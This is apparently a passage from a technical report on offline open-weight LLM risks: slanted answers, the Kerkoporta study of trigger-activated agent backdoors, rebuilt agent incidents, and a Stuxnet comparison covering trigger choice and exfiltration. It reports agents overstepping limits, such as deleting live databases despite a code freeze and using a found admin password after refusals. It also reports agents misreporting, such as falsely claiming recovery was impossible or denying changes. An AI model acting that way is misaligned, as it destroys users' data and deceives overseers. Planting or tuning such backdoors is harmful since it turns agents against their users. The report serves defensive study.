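A local user can sometimes find out what R1's answer leaves out by reading its written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found that they often differed on sensitive subjects, and that facts could appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. However, some of the answers in *R1dacted* came with no reasoning to check.

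A slanted ranking may contain no error to correct. Suppose 10,000 clinics each use the same offline model to choose between two equally good blood-pressure monitors, A and B. An unbiased model would lead half of them to buy each. If a slight preference for A raises its share to 52%, 200 clinics buy A that would otherwise have bought B. At $5,000 an order, that shifts $1 million in sales from B to A. Yet no single answer looks wrong, because A is a reasonable choice, and no clinic can tell whether it was one of the 200.

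This assumes that every clinic follows the model's recommendation. If only half do, the preference in the model's answers must be twice as strong to shift the same number of orders.

A tester can find such a preference by describing the same two offers many times in varied wording and swapping the manufacturers' names in half of the requests. If the clinics' 2-point shift comes directly from the model's answers, the model will choose a given offer 52% of the time under A's name and 48% under B's. By the formula used earlier for Qwen3-Coder, detecting this gap with 80% probability takes about 2,450 answers for each arrangement of names. Collecting that many is impractical for a clinic. A testing company can do it easily, since it can run an open-weight model as often as it likes, but it has to think of testing those manufacturers.

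### Asking a second model

Users can also compare the model's advice with other sources, which often exposes false statements. The tests above suggest that a Chinese and an American model will disagree about many Chinese political questions, so a user who asks both will at least know to look further. Users can do this offline, since a laptop can store several models and run them one at a time.

As with invented packages, checking answers with a second model helps less if it is related to the first. If two models each mislead the user on 20% of questions and their mistakes are independent, both will mislead on only 4%. If one is a retrained copy of the other, both could mislead on the same 20%, and their agreement would make the wrong answers more convincing.

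A user may not know that two models are related. Colville and colleagues report that 39% of the retrained models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 started from Qwen models. Many Chinese open-weight models have licences that let a company build on them without disclosing which one it used. Unrelated models can also learn the same slant from the same public documents, as the *Nature* study suggests for Chinese state media.

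Versions retrained to remove censorship can have other problems. Perplexity, an American AI company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts and released the result as R1-1776. R1-1776 gave none of the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues were looking for. But two other models compared its answers with those the original R1 gave under the "Okay, the user is asking" method, and rated the original more accurate in about 60% of 600 cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

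Asking a model the same question in two languages can reveal a slant without a second model. In CEIAS's test of the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese statements largely displaced GLM-5's answers 8% of the time in English and 62% of the time in Mandarin. Qwen 3.5's rate was about 14% in both languages, so matching answers don't prove that a model is neutral.

These checks help only users who see a reason to make them. The clinic in the earlier example might ask a second model, get the answer that B is better, and conclude that both monitors are fine. The clinic would be right, but it still wouldn't have discovered the first model's bias. For a large purchase, it is safer to write down the criteria first and score each product against its specifications. The model can then help find the facts without choosing the product.

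For factual questions, an offline user can give the model a saved document instead of relying on its memory. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship in its output. Newer models may behave differently, but the user can check the summary against the original text.

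## The Kerkoporta experiment: agents that run harmful commands

Slanted advice does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent's output can do harm directly because the harness carries out the model's tool calls. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University and Microsoft, tested two small open-weight models with a backdoor that made them request harmful actions, such as deleting the user's files. When an agent read a certain phrase in a project, the stronger versions of the backdoor succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials. The name refers to a gate in Constantinople's walls that somebody reportedly left open in 1453.

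### From tool call to action

Suppose a user asks an agent how a project's tests are organised. The model might begin with a tool call like the first line below, which lists the files in the `tests` folder. The second line would delete that folder:

```json
{"tool": "run_command", "command": "ls tests"}
{"tool": "run_command", "command": "rm -r tests"}
```

Both are correctly formatted, so a harness that checks only the format will run either one and return the result to the model. The harness often runs commands with all of the user's permissions.

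An agent with the user's permissions can delete any file the user can delete, read saved passwords, and change settings outside the project. The vulnerable login page in the earlier example did no damage until a developer put it online, but a deletion takes effect as soon as the harness runs the command. Similarly, an agent allowed to run installers can install an invented package before anyone checks the name.

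A careful review of the finished code doesn't replace a check on the agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could copy a file of passwords and then write a login page whose code has no flaws.

### What the two models did

The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with about 4 billion and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was a fixed phrase that the researchers put into a project, either as a file name or inside a file. The user's request never contained the phrase. The agent came across it during ordinary work, such as reading a project's introduction to summarise the project.

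Syros and colleagues tested three harmful actions, each with a weaker and a stronger version of the backdoor. They used five public repositories that were new to the models and did 20 runs on each with the trigger and 20 without it.

| Harmful action | Smaller model: weaker, stronger | Larger model: weaker, stronger | Needs a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the workspace | 63.4%, 84.4% | 49.2%, 94.0% | No |
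| Send the user's commands to an attacker | 32.7%, 94.8% | 58.4%, 84.1% | Yes |
| Open the machine to remote access | 44.3%, 89.7% | 57.9%, 89.0% | Yes |

The rates cover only runs in which the agent came across the trigger, which happened in at least 90 of every 100. A run counted as a success only if the harness carried out the action and the action worked.

Without the phrase, only the larger model with the stronger remote-access backdoor requested the backdoor's action, in five of 100 runs, all on the same repository. Someone who tried these models on ordinary projects would probably have noticed nothing. The agent could finish the user's task while it leaked commands or opened remote access, and in the researchers' example its closing message mentions only the task.

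The weaker versions' results varied widely around their averages. The smaller model deleted the workspace in every run on one repository and in none on another. On tasks similar to those in their training, the weaker versions succeeded at least 85.9% of the time, so an attacker who tested only on such tasks would overestimate how well the backdoor works elsewhere.

Syros and colleagues write that the altered models can outperform the originals, which would give people a reason to download them. The smaller model did so on one of two coding benchmarks, scoring 35.6% against the original's 31.0%, but it scored slightly lower on the other. The larger model scored lower on both when all runs are counted, with 47.3% against 54.3% on the harder one. A user who compared it with the original might notice the lower scores, but would more likely blame poor training than suspect a backdoor.

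The backdoor's success rate also depended on the harness. The researchers had built the backdoor around Claude Code. The smaller model's success rate was 97.0% with Claude Code, 74.0% with Pi and 37.3% with Codex, and the larger model's was 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Another version acted only if the harness offered one particular tool. With that tool, it succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. A tester therefore has to use the same harness and tools as the eventual user.

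### How far the results reach

These were small models, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger ones would behave the same way. The success rate didn't consistently rise or fall between the two sizes tested. The researchers left out settings where a person approves the agent's actions. They didn't release their altered models.

Before requesting the harmful action, the models usually wrote in their reasoning that they had seen the trigger. In versions that didn't do this, the attack's success rate fell to between zero and 1% on unfamiliar repositories, although the larger model still succeeded 60.9% of the time on familiar tasks. A harness that checked the reasoning before running each command could therefore have stopped most of these attacks. But Syros and colleagues cite other research in which backdoored models produced harmless-looking reasoning, so such reasoning doesn't prove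 that a model is safe.

### What being offline stops

Deleting the workspace needs no connection, so an offline user loses files as quickly as anyone else.

The leak does need a network connection. It works by changing a settings file that the command-line program reads when it starts, so that every command the user types also goes to the attacker. Nothing reaches the attacker while the machine is offline, but the change stays in the file even after the user deletes the model, so the leak can begin once the machine reconnects.

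Remote access also requires a network route to the machine. An attacker on the internet can't reach the machine while it is disconnected, but if it is on a closed office network, someone on another computer in the building might be able to connect.

All three actions still work if a user blocks only the inference engine and lets the agent run commands with network access.

### The Replit accident

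An agent can delete data without any backdoor. Replit lets people build web applications by giving instructions to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application there when the agent deleted its live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database contained records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

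Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent ignored repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old data was impossible, but he tried it anyway and it worked.

The agent's development work used the same database as the live application, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest problem. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but such after-the-fact explanations are unreliable.

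A shared database is a more testable explanation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the incident offline for agents based on five current models. The agents had to fix a bug in a project whose automated tests used the production database, so running the tests erased live data. Agents erased data this way in about half of the sessions. In a second version, identical except that the tests used a temporary database, no data was lost in any of 15 sessions. These results support SaaStr's diagnosis, but they don't show that the original agent made the same mistake, because SaaStr describes direct commands to the database and doesn't mention tests.

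Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents in this way. Depending on the model, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. Because every scenario comes from a reported incident, these rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in everyday work.

Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. Publicised cases are skewed towards accidents, because people notice an accident at once and may never notice a backdoor. But the count suggests that accidents deserve at least as much attention as attacks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes them as a problem of authorisation, in which the agent can finish the task but also does things the user never allowed. In one of the paper's harmless tasks, three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file.

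Many defences for agents search for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads. These defences won't prevent accidents like the rebuilt ones, which contain no hidden instructions. They would probably also miss a backdoor's trigger, because the trigger can be a meaningless phrase and the harmful command comes from the model's weights.

In the rebuilt incidents, Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool result, for instance that the tests would erase the production database. Harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. But only someone who already knows about the danger can write such a warning, and Lemkin's team didn't know. The measures below limit the damage even when nobody has foreseen the danger.

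### Limited permissions

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. After the accident, Replit separated the two databases, and its documentation says the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. On a local machine, the user can run the agent under a separate account that can write only to the project folder. That would prevent the leak in the Kerkoporta experiment by stopping the agent from changing the user's settings files. It wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the workspace, because the agent needs to change and delete files there to do its work.

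The same problem arises with databases. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small, locally run open-weight models vague tasks, such as cleaning up a test database. These models had no backdoor. With each database in its default configuration, the share of trials that permanently destroyed protected records ranged from zero on one system to 15% on two others. In more than half of these losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy.

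The researchers then restricted the agents' permissions, mostly following the database makers' recommendations. On most systems, the agents could no longer remove whole tables but could still delete individual records. The restrictions eliminated losses of original records on two of the eight systems where the researchers could test them, but made very little difference on four others, including the popular PostgreSQL and MySQL. A list of permitted commands is not enough to determine whether a particular deletion is right.

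A restricted agent may also find a way around the restriction. The researchers left an administrator's password in a table, and in 24 of 4,032 trials an agent read and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. This was rare overall, but the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model did it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar incident at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. They report that a coding agent whose own credentials didn't work found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the production database.

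Limited permissions therefore work only if the user also keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Their main drawback is the time they take to set up. If they are too strict, the agent can't finish legitimate work, and the user may be tempted to give it full access again.

### Disposable workspaces

A user can also give the agent a copy of the project in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine, and discard the sandbox afterwards. If the agent deletes everything, the original remains, and any settings file it changed disappears with the sandbox. If the sandbox has no network access and contains no passwords, an attacker gets nothing from the other two actions in the Kerkoporta experiment.

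Sandboxing the agent is probably the best protection against an untrusted model, but it is inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. An offline user has to put every package the agent may need into the sandbox in advance and copy the finished work out afterward. If the copied files include a harmful script, it will run outside the sandbox when somebody starts it.

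In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, as Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Users should therefore check that their own isolation works. A simple check is to run commands inside the sandbox that try to open a website, reach another computer on the local network, and write a file outside the project. All of these commands should fail. This check finds configuration mistakes but not undiscovered flaws in the sandbox software.

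### Backups

Backups can make a deletion reversible. Kaya and colleagues ran typical mistakes on four database systems, without using a model, and found that the minimum backups recommended by the systems' makers restored every protected record. On two of the systems, however, an administrator account that the mistake had created was still there after the restore. Backups also can't undo a data leak.

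Backups protect against an agent's harmful commands only if the agent can't delete them. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database together with its automatic backups, and the data came back only because Amazon's support staff had another copy. PocketOS kept its backups in the same storage as its database, so an agent deleted both, and the storage provider recovered the data from its own copies. People who run everything on their own hardware have no provider to recover their data.

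A developer's project history is not a sufficient backup either. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* recounts a developer's report that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files. The evidence is weak because the report comes from a Reddit post that the developer later removed. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had mistaken links to other folders for ordinary folders and followed them to the developer's working files. The incident also left the Git repository, which stored the project's history, unrecoverable. At about 468 files per second, a person watching the screen could hardly have stopped the deletion in time.

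Backups take up storage, and restoring one can erase good work. By default, Replit lets users restore a production database to any second in the past seven days, and keeping a longer history uses more paid storage. Restoring replaces the current data, so it also erases any correct changes made since that moment. With one backup a day, a user can lose up to a day's work. An offline user can copy the project to an external disk and unplug the disk before the agent starts.

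### Human approval

The harness can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. This restores the human step that agents remove and could stop all three actions in the Kerkoporta experiment, if the user recognises the commands as dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, the five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm actions.

Real users often approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who didn't know which behaviour was under study. Each session included an approval request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

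Anthropic's automated check, which uses a classifier to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose.

People did better in an informal test, a browser game about approving agents' commands. Players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. They were presumably looking for threats, so people at work are likely to do worse. Some commands are also hard to judge. Nearly 46% of players approved one that displays a personal settings file, which is harmless for some developers but reveals passwords for others.

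Each request also interrupts the user. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each answer takes five seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes a day answering, and reading the commands properly would take much longer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 public reports of agents damaging files, observes that frequent requests lead people to approve everything automatically.

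It may be better to ask less often. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests for individual actions. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the difference suggests that they at least read the plans. A harness could let routine commands through and ask only about those that delete files, change anything outside the workspace or use the network. An offline user can set this up with fixed rules, but not with Anthropic's check, which depends on the company's servers.

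### Logs

A log records which commands the harness ran and what happened. The user can check it to see what to restore and whether the agent changed anything else, though it can't prevent the first deletion. In the Kerkoporta experiment, a log would have contained the harmful command and, if the harness saved the model's reasoning, the part where the model acknowledged the trigger.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which they did damage, mostly because they reached their 15-step limit before reporting. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Lemkin could have lost the data for good by believing the agent's statement that recovery was impossible.

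The harness should write the log to a place where the agent can't change it, such as another account or another machine. Logs take up space, and they need protection because they may contain passwords or private documents that the agent has read. Somebody has to read them. An offline user can have a program search them for deletions and changes to settings files, and should do this before reconnecting the machine, while data still can't leak over the network.

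## Sabotage without remote control: Stuxnet and hidden model behaviour

Syros and colleagues point out that an attacker who publishes a backdoored model can't choose who runs it, in which harness or on what machine. Most intruders keep far more control through a command-and-control link to the machines they have compromised.

Suppose an attacker gets ordinary malicious software onto a thousand office computers, and each copy keeps a connection back to the attacker. Each copy reports where it is, so the attacker can pick out the three computers that belong to a bank. The connection also lets the attacker delay the theft until a holiday weekend, send a new program if the old one fails, copy out customer records, and check that the records are complete.

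Malicious software on an offline machine can't receive instructions from its developers, so they have to decide as much as possible about what it will do before they release it. The developers of Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, did this in unusual detail.

### How Stuxnet reached and recognised its target

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Stuxnet was designed to wear out their fragile rotors. A Belarusian security company reported the program in June 2010, but Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, traces an early version to 2007. He also names US government agencies as likely suspects.

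The plant's machinery ran on industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and set motor speeds. Engineers program a controller from a Windows computer and can then unplug that computer. These Windows computers probably had no internet access, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec. Langner explains that the attackers instead infected contractors, who had weaker security and carried Stuxnet in on laptops and USB sticks. The early version spread only when someone opened an infected project file in Siemens's engineering software. The later version could also copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks.

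Stuxnet did nothing to a controller until it had checked what the controller ran. The later version looked for a particular Siemens model connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of motors, from either or both of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. It then counted readings from the converters, up to 60 a minute, while they ran at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The sabotage began only after a counter had risen from 1,187,136 to 2,299,104. With 1,440 minutes in a day, the shortest possible wait was

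$$\frac{2{,}299{,}104 - 1{,}187{,}136}{60 \times 1{,}440} \approx 12.9\ \text{days}$$

Two hours later, Stuxnet raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. For these centrifuges, that meant 84,600 turns a minute instead of the normal 63,000. After about 27 more days, it slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again over 50 minutes. It then kept alternating between speeding them up and slowing them down. Nobody had to send a command, because the program already contained everything the sabotage required.

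### How it hid the effect

The early version closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack so that the control room's screens showed nothing unusual. Langner notes that many accounts wrongly attribute this replay to the later version. The later version suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last normal speed in the controller's memory for any display to read. It also intercepted engineers' requests to see the controller's code and hid its own additions.

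Langner argues that the attackers deliberately avoided a sudden catastrophe. Iran's centrifuges already broke often, so a higher rate of breakage could pass for poor engineering. The loss of hundreds at once would have prompted an investigation.

The same disguise makes the results hard to measure. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and considers Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner adds that no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the problems at Natanz could have had another cause.

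### Where Stuxnet did use outside servers

Stuxnet did have some command and control. On computers with internet access, the later version contacted two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark. It sent them the computer's name and network addresses and reported whether Siemens's engineering software was installed. The servers could send back any program for the computer to run, although Symantec had not seen them do so.

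Updates could also travel without the internet. Infected computers on the same local network compared versions, and the older copy replaced itself with the newer one. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 Command and Control Capabilities* describes a similar system in the early version, in which one USB stick could bring an update into an isolated network. The attackers could use that version's four servers only to deliver new code, not to direct the malware in detail.

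The attackers could therefore follow the program's spread and might have changed their plan, but the sabotage didn't require them to do either. In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers, and Stuxnet kept running without them. According to Langner, the attackers couldn't have stopped it even before then, because the program had no way to remove the malicious code from an infected controller.

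### A logic bomb that waited for a dismissal

Insiders have used the same principle with much less effort by planting logic bombs, which are pieces of code hidden in a system to do damage when a certain condition is met. In August 2025, a US court sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison for sabotage that included a logic bomb.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Davis Lu's employer in Ohio cut back his responsibilities and access in 2018. Lu then wrote code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in its staff directory. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". When the company put him on leave on 9 September 2019, the code locked out thousands of people around the world. This and his other sabotage, which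 included crashing servers, cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Lu's condition was nearly ideal. It depended on a single entry in one company's directory, so it could not be met anywhere else, and it was almost certain to be met if the company ever dismissed him. He would not need access to the network when that happened. But he could write such a condition only because he worked there and knew how the directory was set up, and the condition directly implicated him.

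### What a model's publisher can settle in advance

Someone who publishes a backdoored model has neither Lu's inside knowledge nor the contractors who carried Stuxnet into the plant.

| Function | Stuxnet | Backdoored model running offline |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Infected contractors, then checked for specific equipment | Anyone can download it, and the trigger only limits where it acts |
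| Timing | Counted about 13 days of normal operation | Acts when a date, phrase or situation appears in its input |
| New instructions | Possible through servers, local networks and USB sticks | Only if users install a new version or give the model text from the attacker |
| Stolen data | Computer details, where there was a connection | Only if a person or another program carries the data out |
| Confirmation | Reports of infections, but no clear count of broken centrifuges | None, unless the effects show up somewhere public |

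A trigger can replace much of a remote operator's control over victims and timing. It can be anything in the text the model receives, such as a company's name in a source file or the subject of a report. An agent can find out more by listing files and running commands. However, the model can't count readings for 13 days as Stuxnet did, because its weights don't change between sessions. The agent would have to keep the count in a file, where somebody might find it.

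A model also responds less reliably than a conventional program. Stuxnet's test for 33 converters gave the same result every time, but in the Kerkoporta experiment, the success of the planted commands varied widely with the project and the harness.

Testing in advance can make up for some of this. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, which only a government could arrange. A model's publisher can test far more easily. Syros and colleagues explain that an attacker can connect a popular harness to a model on their own computer and read everything the harness sends. But the publisher can't test a backdoor on victims' private projects. If it fails there, the publisher can only release a corrected version, and offline users may keep the old file for years.

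An outsider may still be able to choose when the hidden behaviour starts. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a style of writing, such as verse or the language of the Bible. In its scenario, a company uses a backdoored model to summarise emails and support requests. The attacker sends the company a message with a few sentences in the right style, and the model adds a web link of the attacker's choice to its summary.

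This could work even if the model is offline, as long as somebody copies incoming messages to its machine. If an employee then opens the link on a connected computer, the attacker learns from the visit that the backdoor works. But the attacker has to know, or guess, which companies use the model. The message can also trigger only behaviour the publisher has already planted, so the attacker has less freedom than with a live connection.

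### Broad and narrow conditions

Stuxnet's developers seem to have struggled to choose the condition that would trigger the sabotage. The early version waited for a combination of readings that, in Langner's words, might occur "only once in a blue moon". It was so closely fitted to the plant that almost any change in the equipment could have made it useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in each group. The later version had a simpler condition and acted about once a month. It was also easier to notice, because staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

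The 2010 discovery had more to do with how the later version spread. Its new methods of copying itself looked suspicious to antivirus researchers, and they took it to about 100,000 computers in over 155 countries. The early version had looked much like a normal Siemens project file. An antivirus service received a sample of it in 2007, but nobody recognised what it was.

A model's publisher has the same problem, and some arithmetic shows how severe it can be. Suppose the trigger is a fairly uncommon word that has nothing to do with the target and appears in a share $p$ of all sessions. The chance that the backdoor acts at least once in $n$ sessions at the target is

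$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For the backdoor to have a 90% chance of acting at least once in 1,000 sessions, its chance $p$ of acting in each session has to be about 0.23%. If other people use the same model for 100,000 sessions, the backdoor will also act about 230 times in theirs. If each of those occasions has only a 1% chance of leading someone to discover the backdoor, the chance that nobody discovers it is $0.99^{230}$, or about 10%.

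Using the name of a confidential project at the target as the trigger would avoid nearly all of those 230 occasions. But the attack would then work only if the attacker knew the name, the target chose this model, and somebody used the model on that project before the project ended or was renamed.

An attacker therefore needs a condition that is common at the target and rare everywhere else, as Lu's was. Public information can help, since an organisation's web address probably appears throughout its own code and seldom in other people's. But a suspicious organisation can easily test for such a trigger by giving the model the same task with and without its address.

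### What an attacker can still achieve

Immediate damage is the simplest possibility, because an agent can delete files without outside help. But the attacker gains little beyond the damage itself, and the victim will probably notice and stop using the model.

Sabotage that degrades work can go on for much longer. Fast16, a sabotage program from around 2005 that researchers described in April 2026, worked this way. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) quotes Fast16's discoverers, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk, as finding that it altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports that it gave engineers, probably in Iran, false data that made nuclear warhead tests appear to have failed. The attackers didn't need to receive anything from the program,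 because the engineers would waste time on problems that didn't exist.

Fast16 changed other programs while they ran. An offline model without tools can affect a calculation only through what it writes, for instance by putting a slightly wrong constant in a script that calculates how much weight a beam can carry. An engineer could find the error by repeating the calculation with established software.

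A weakness left for later is more valuable to an attacker because it can provide the remote control that an offline model lacks. If an offline model leaves a security check out of code that an online shop's website runs, an attacker can target that shop through the website, choose when to attack, send whatever requests seem useful, download customer records, and see at once whether the attack worked.

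*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) compares backdoored models to Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of producing the random numbers that encryption relies on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST approved it in 2006. Its specification contained two fixed numbers, and anyone who knew a secret relationship between them could predict the method's output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. They could then have broken the encryption of products that used the method, without any contact with the people who built them.

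Kaplan accepts that nobody has definitively confirmed the NSA's intentions. Anyone who plants a weakness also risks someone else exploiting it. In 2012, somebody replaced one of the numbers in firewalls made by Juniper and could then exploit the weakness themselves.

### Getting data off an isolated machine

Theft is the hardest function to replace. Kaplan trained a very small Qwen model, with about 500 million weights, to recognise confidential drug research, email it to an outside address, and then answer the user's question normally. The email tool was a dummy. Kaplan, whose company sells software that monitors what agents do, argues that running a model locally doesn't protect against this. That is true if the agent has a working email tool, but on an isolated machine the message can leave only if the machine later reconnects.

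If the machine never reconnects, something else has to carry the data. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers that it and its predecessors had infected, so an infected USB stick taken out of an isolated network carried the record with it. Symantec used 3,280 recovered copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran.

A model's weights can't collect such a record. An agent would have to hide the data in a file, such as a program or a report, and a person would have to take that file to a connected machine. The attacker would then have to get the file. If it became part of a public website, the attacker could download it, but most files from an isolated machine never become public. A user can make this less likely by checking what leaves the machine and copying out only the files somebody needs.

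### Poor aim against wide adoption

Anyone who wants to hit one particular organisation would find an offline model a poor weapon. Suppose the target has a 1 in 20 chance of adopting the model and a 1 in 4 chance of using it for the right task, the backdoor works half the time, and reviewers miss the result half the time. The chance of success is then

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{320}$$

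or about 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but each step is a real requirement, and Stuxnet's authors could improve their odds at several of them by choosing which contractors to infect and sending updates.

Publishing the model also gives everyone a permanent copy of the evidence of any backdoor. Stuxnet's developers left the code of the early attack in the later version, and Langner calls that code by far the best clue to the program's target. A well-known company could lose its whole business if somebody found a backdoor in its model. Companies and agencies in its own country may also be running the model. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state supplies its AI companies with backdoors and found none.

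The same odds are much less of an obstacle to an attacker who doesn't mind who the victims are. If 100,000 organisations each have a 1 in 320 chance of ending up with a usable weakness, the attacker can expect about 312 victims. Popular models do reach that many people. Kaplan cites a report that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face by mid-2025. Planting the behaviour can also take little data and computing time. Kaplan's demonstration took about 200 training examples and a few minutes on a desktop computer, though the resulting model was too weak for serious work.

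Langner expected Stuxnet's imitators to give up sophistication and reliability so they could attack ordinary power stations and chemical plants, which are numerous and use standard equipment from a few suppliers. Coding agents are similarly standardised, so a harmful tool call that works for one user has a fair chance of working for many others.

Although wide adoption makes up for imprecise targeting, it also makes discovery more likely, because every additional user might notice the sabotage. A single report can warn all the others, as long as it reaches the people who work offline. But if the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, hundreds of users could find and fix the same missing check without suspecting the model, and the attacker could keep exploiting it wherever it had gone unnoticed.

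So a backdoored model is a plausible tool for a criminal group or intelligence agency that wants many vulnerable websites and can search for them afterwards. An attacker who wants to sabotage one isolated plant would do better to infect a contractor's laptop.

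## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases, an offline model causes harm only when a person or program acts on its output. The table compares who or what acts, when a network matters, and what evidence of harm exists.

| Channel | Who or what acts | When a network matters | Evidence so far | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and programs that come with the model | The computer that loads or runs them | Only for sending data out or receiving orders | Malicious files on public hubs | Safe file formats, blocked connections |
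| Vulnerable code, by mistake | A developer who publishes it and a server that runs it | When an attacker reaches the finished program | Accidents in released software | Tests that attack the program |
| Vulnerable code, on a condition | A developer who publishes it and a server or browser that runs it | When an attacker reaches the program, or a browser fetches a planted script | Demonstrations, and a disputed effect in Qwen3-Coder | Tests that attack the program, a search for unexplained additions |
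| Invented or malicious packages | A developer or agent that runs an installer | During installation | Accidents and demonstrations, but no attack traced to a model's advice | A list of reviewed packages |
| Slanted answers | A reader | Never | Political slant in released models, and an experiment that changed opinions | Outside sources, criteria written in advance |
| Agents' commands | The harness | Never for deletion, but always for leaks and remote access | Accidents with live data, and demonstrated backdoors | A disposable workspace, a backup out of the agent's reach |

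The harm in every row depends on what the model writes, except in the first, where a malicious file can do damage regardless of the model's output. The table has no separate row for sabotage without remote control because a hidden behaviour would have to cause harm through one of the channels already listed.

The channels leave users different amounts of time to prevent the damage. Users have to make a backup before an agent starts work, but they may have weeks to test vulnerable code before its release.

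Some harms are much easier to notice than others, so the many reports of deleted files and the lack of reports about slanted purchases don't show which is more common.

### A simple model of expected loss

The expected loss from any of these channels is roughly

$$L = N \times h \times a \times m \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people use the model, $h$ is the chance that an output is harmful, $a$ is the chance that somebody or something acts on it, $m$ is the chance that nobody catches the problem in time, and $c$ is the average damage when that happens.

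Suppose a company asks an offline model for 10,000 pieces of security-sensitive code, and each has a 40% chance of containing a flaw. All the numbers here are illustrative, although 40% is close to Veracode's latest average for such tasks. The company publishes half of the code, and its tests miss half of the flaws, which leaves 1,000 flaws in published software. Most will never hurt anyone, so suppose each has a 1% chance of leading to a break-in that costs $50,000. The expected loss is then $500 per flaw, or $500,000 in total.

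Suppose the model also has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one of every thousand uses. When the trigger is present, the model plants a particular flaw 90% of the time.

| | Ordinary errors | Planted flaw that only strangers might find | Planted flaw that its author exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of the flaw | 40% | 90% | 90% |
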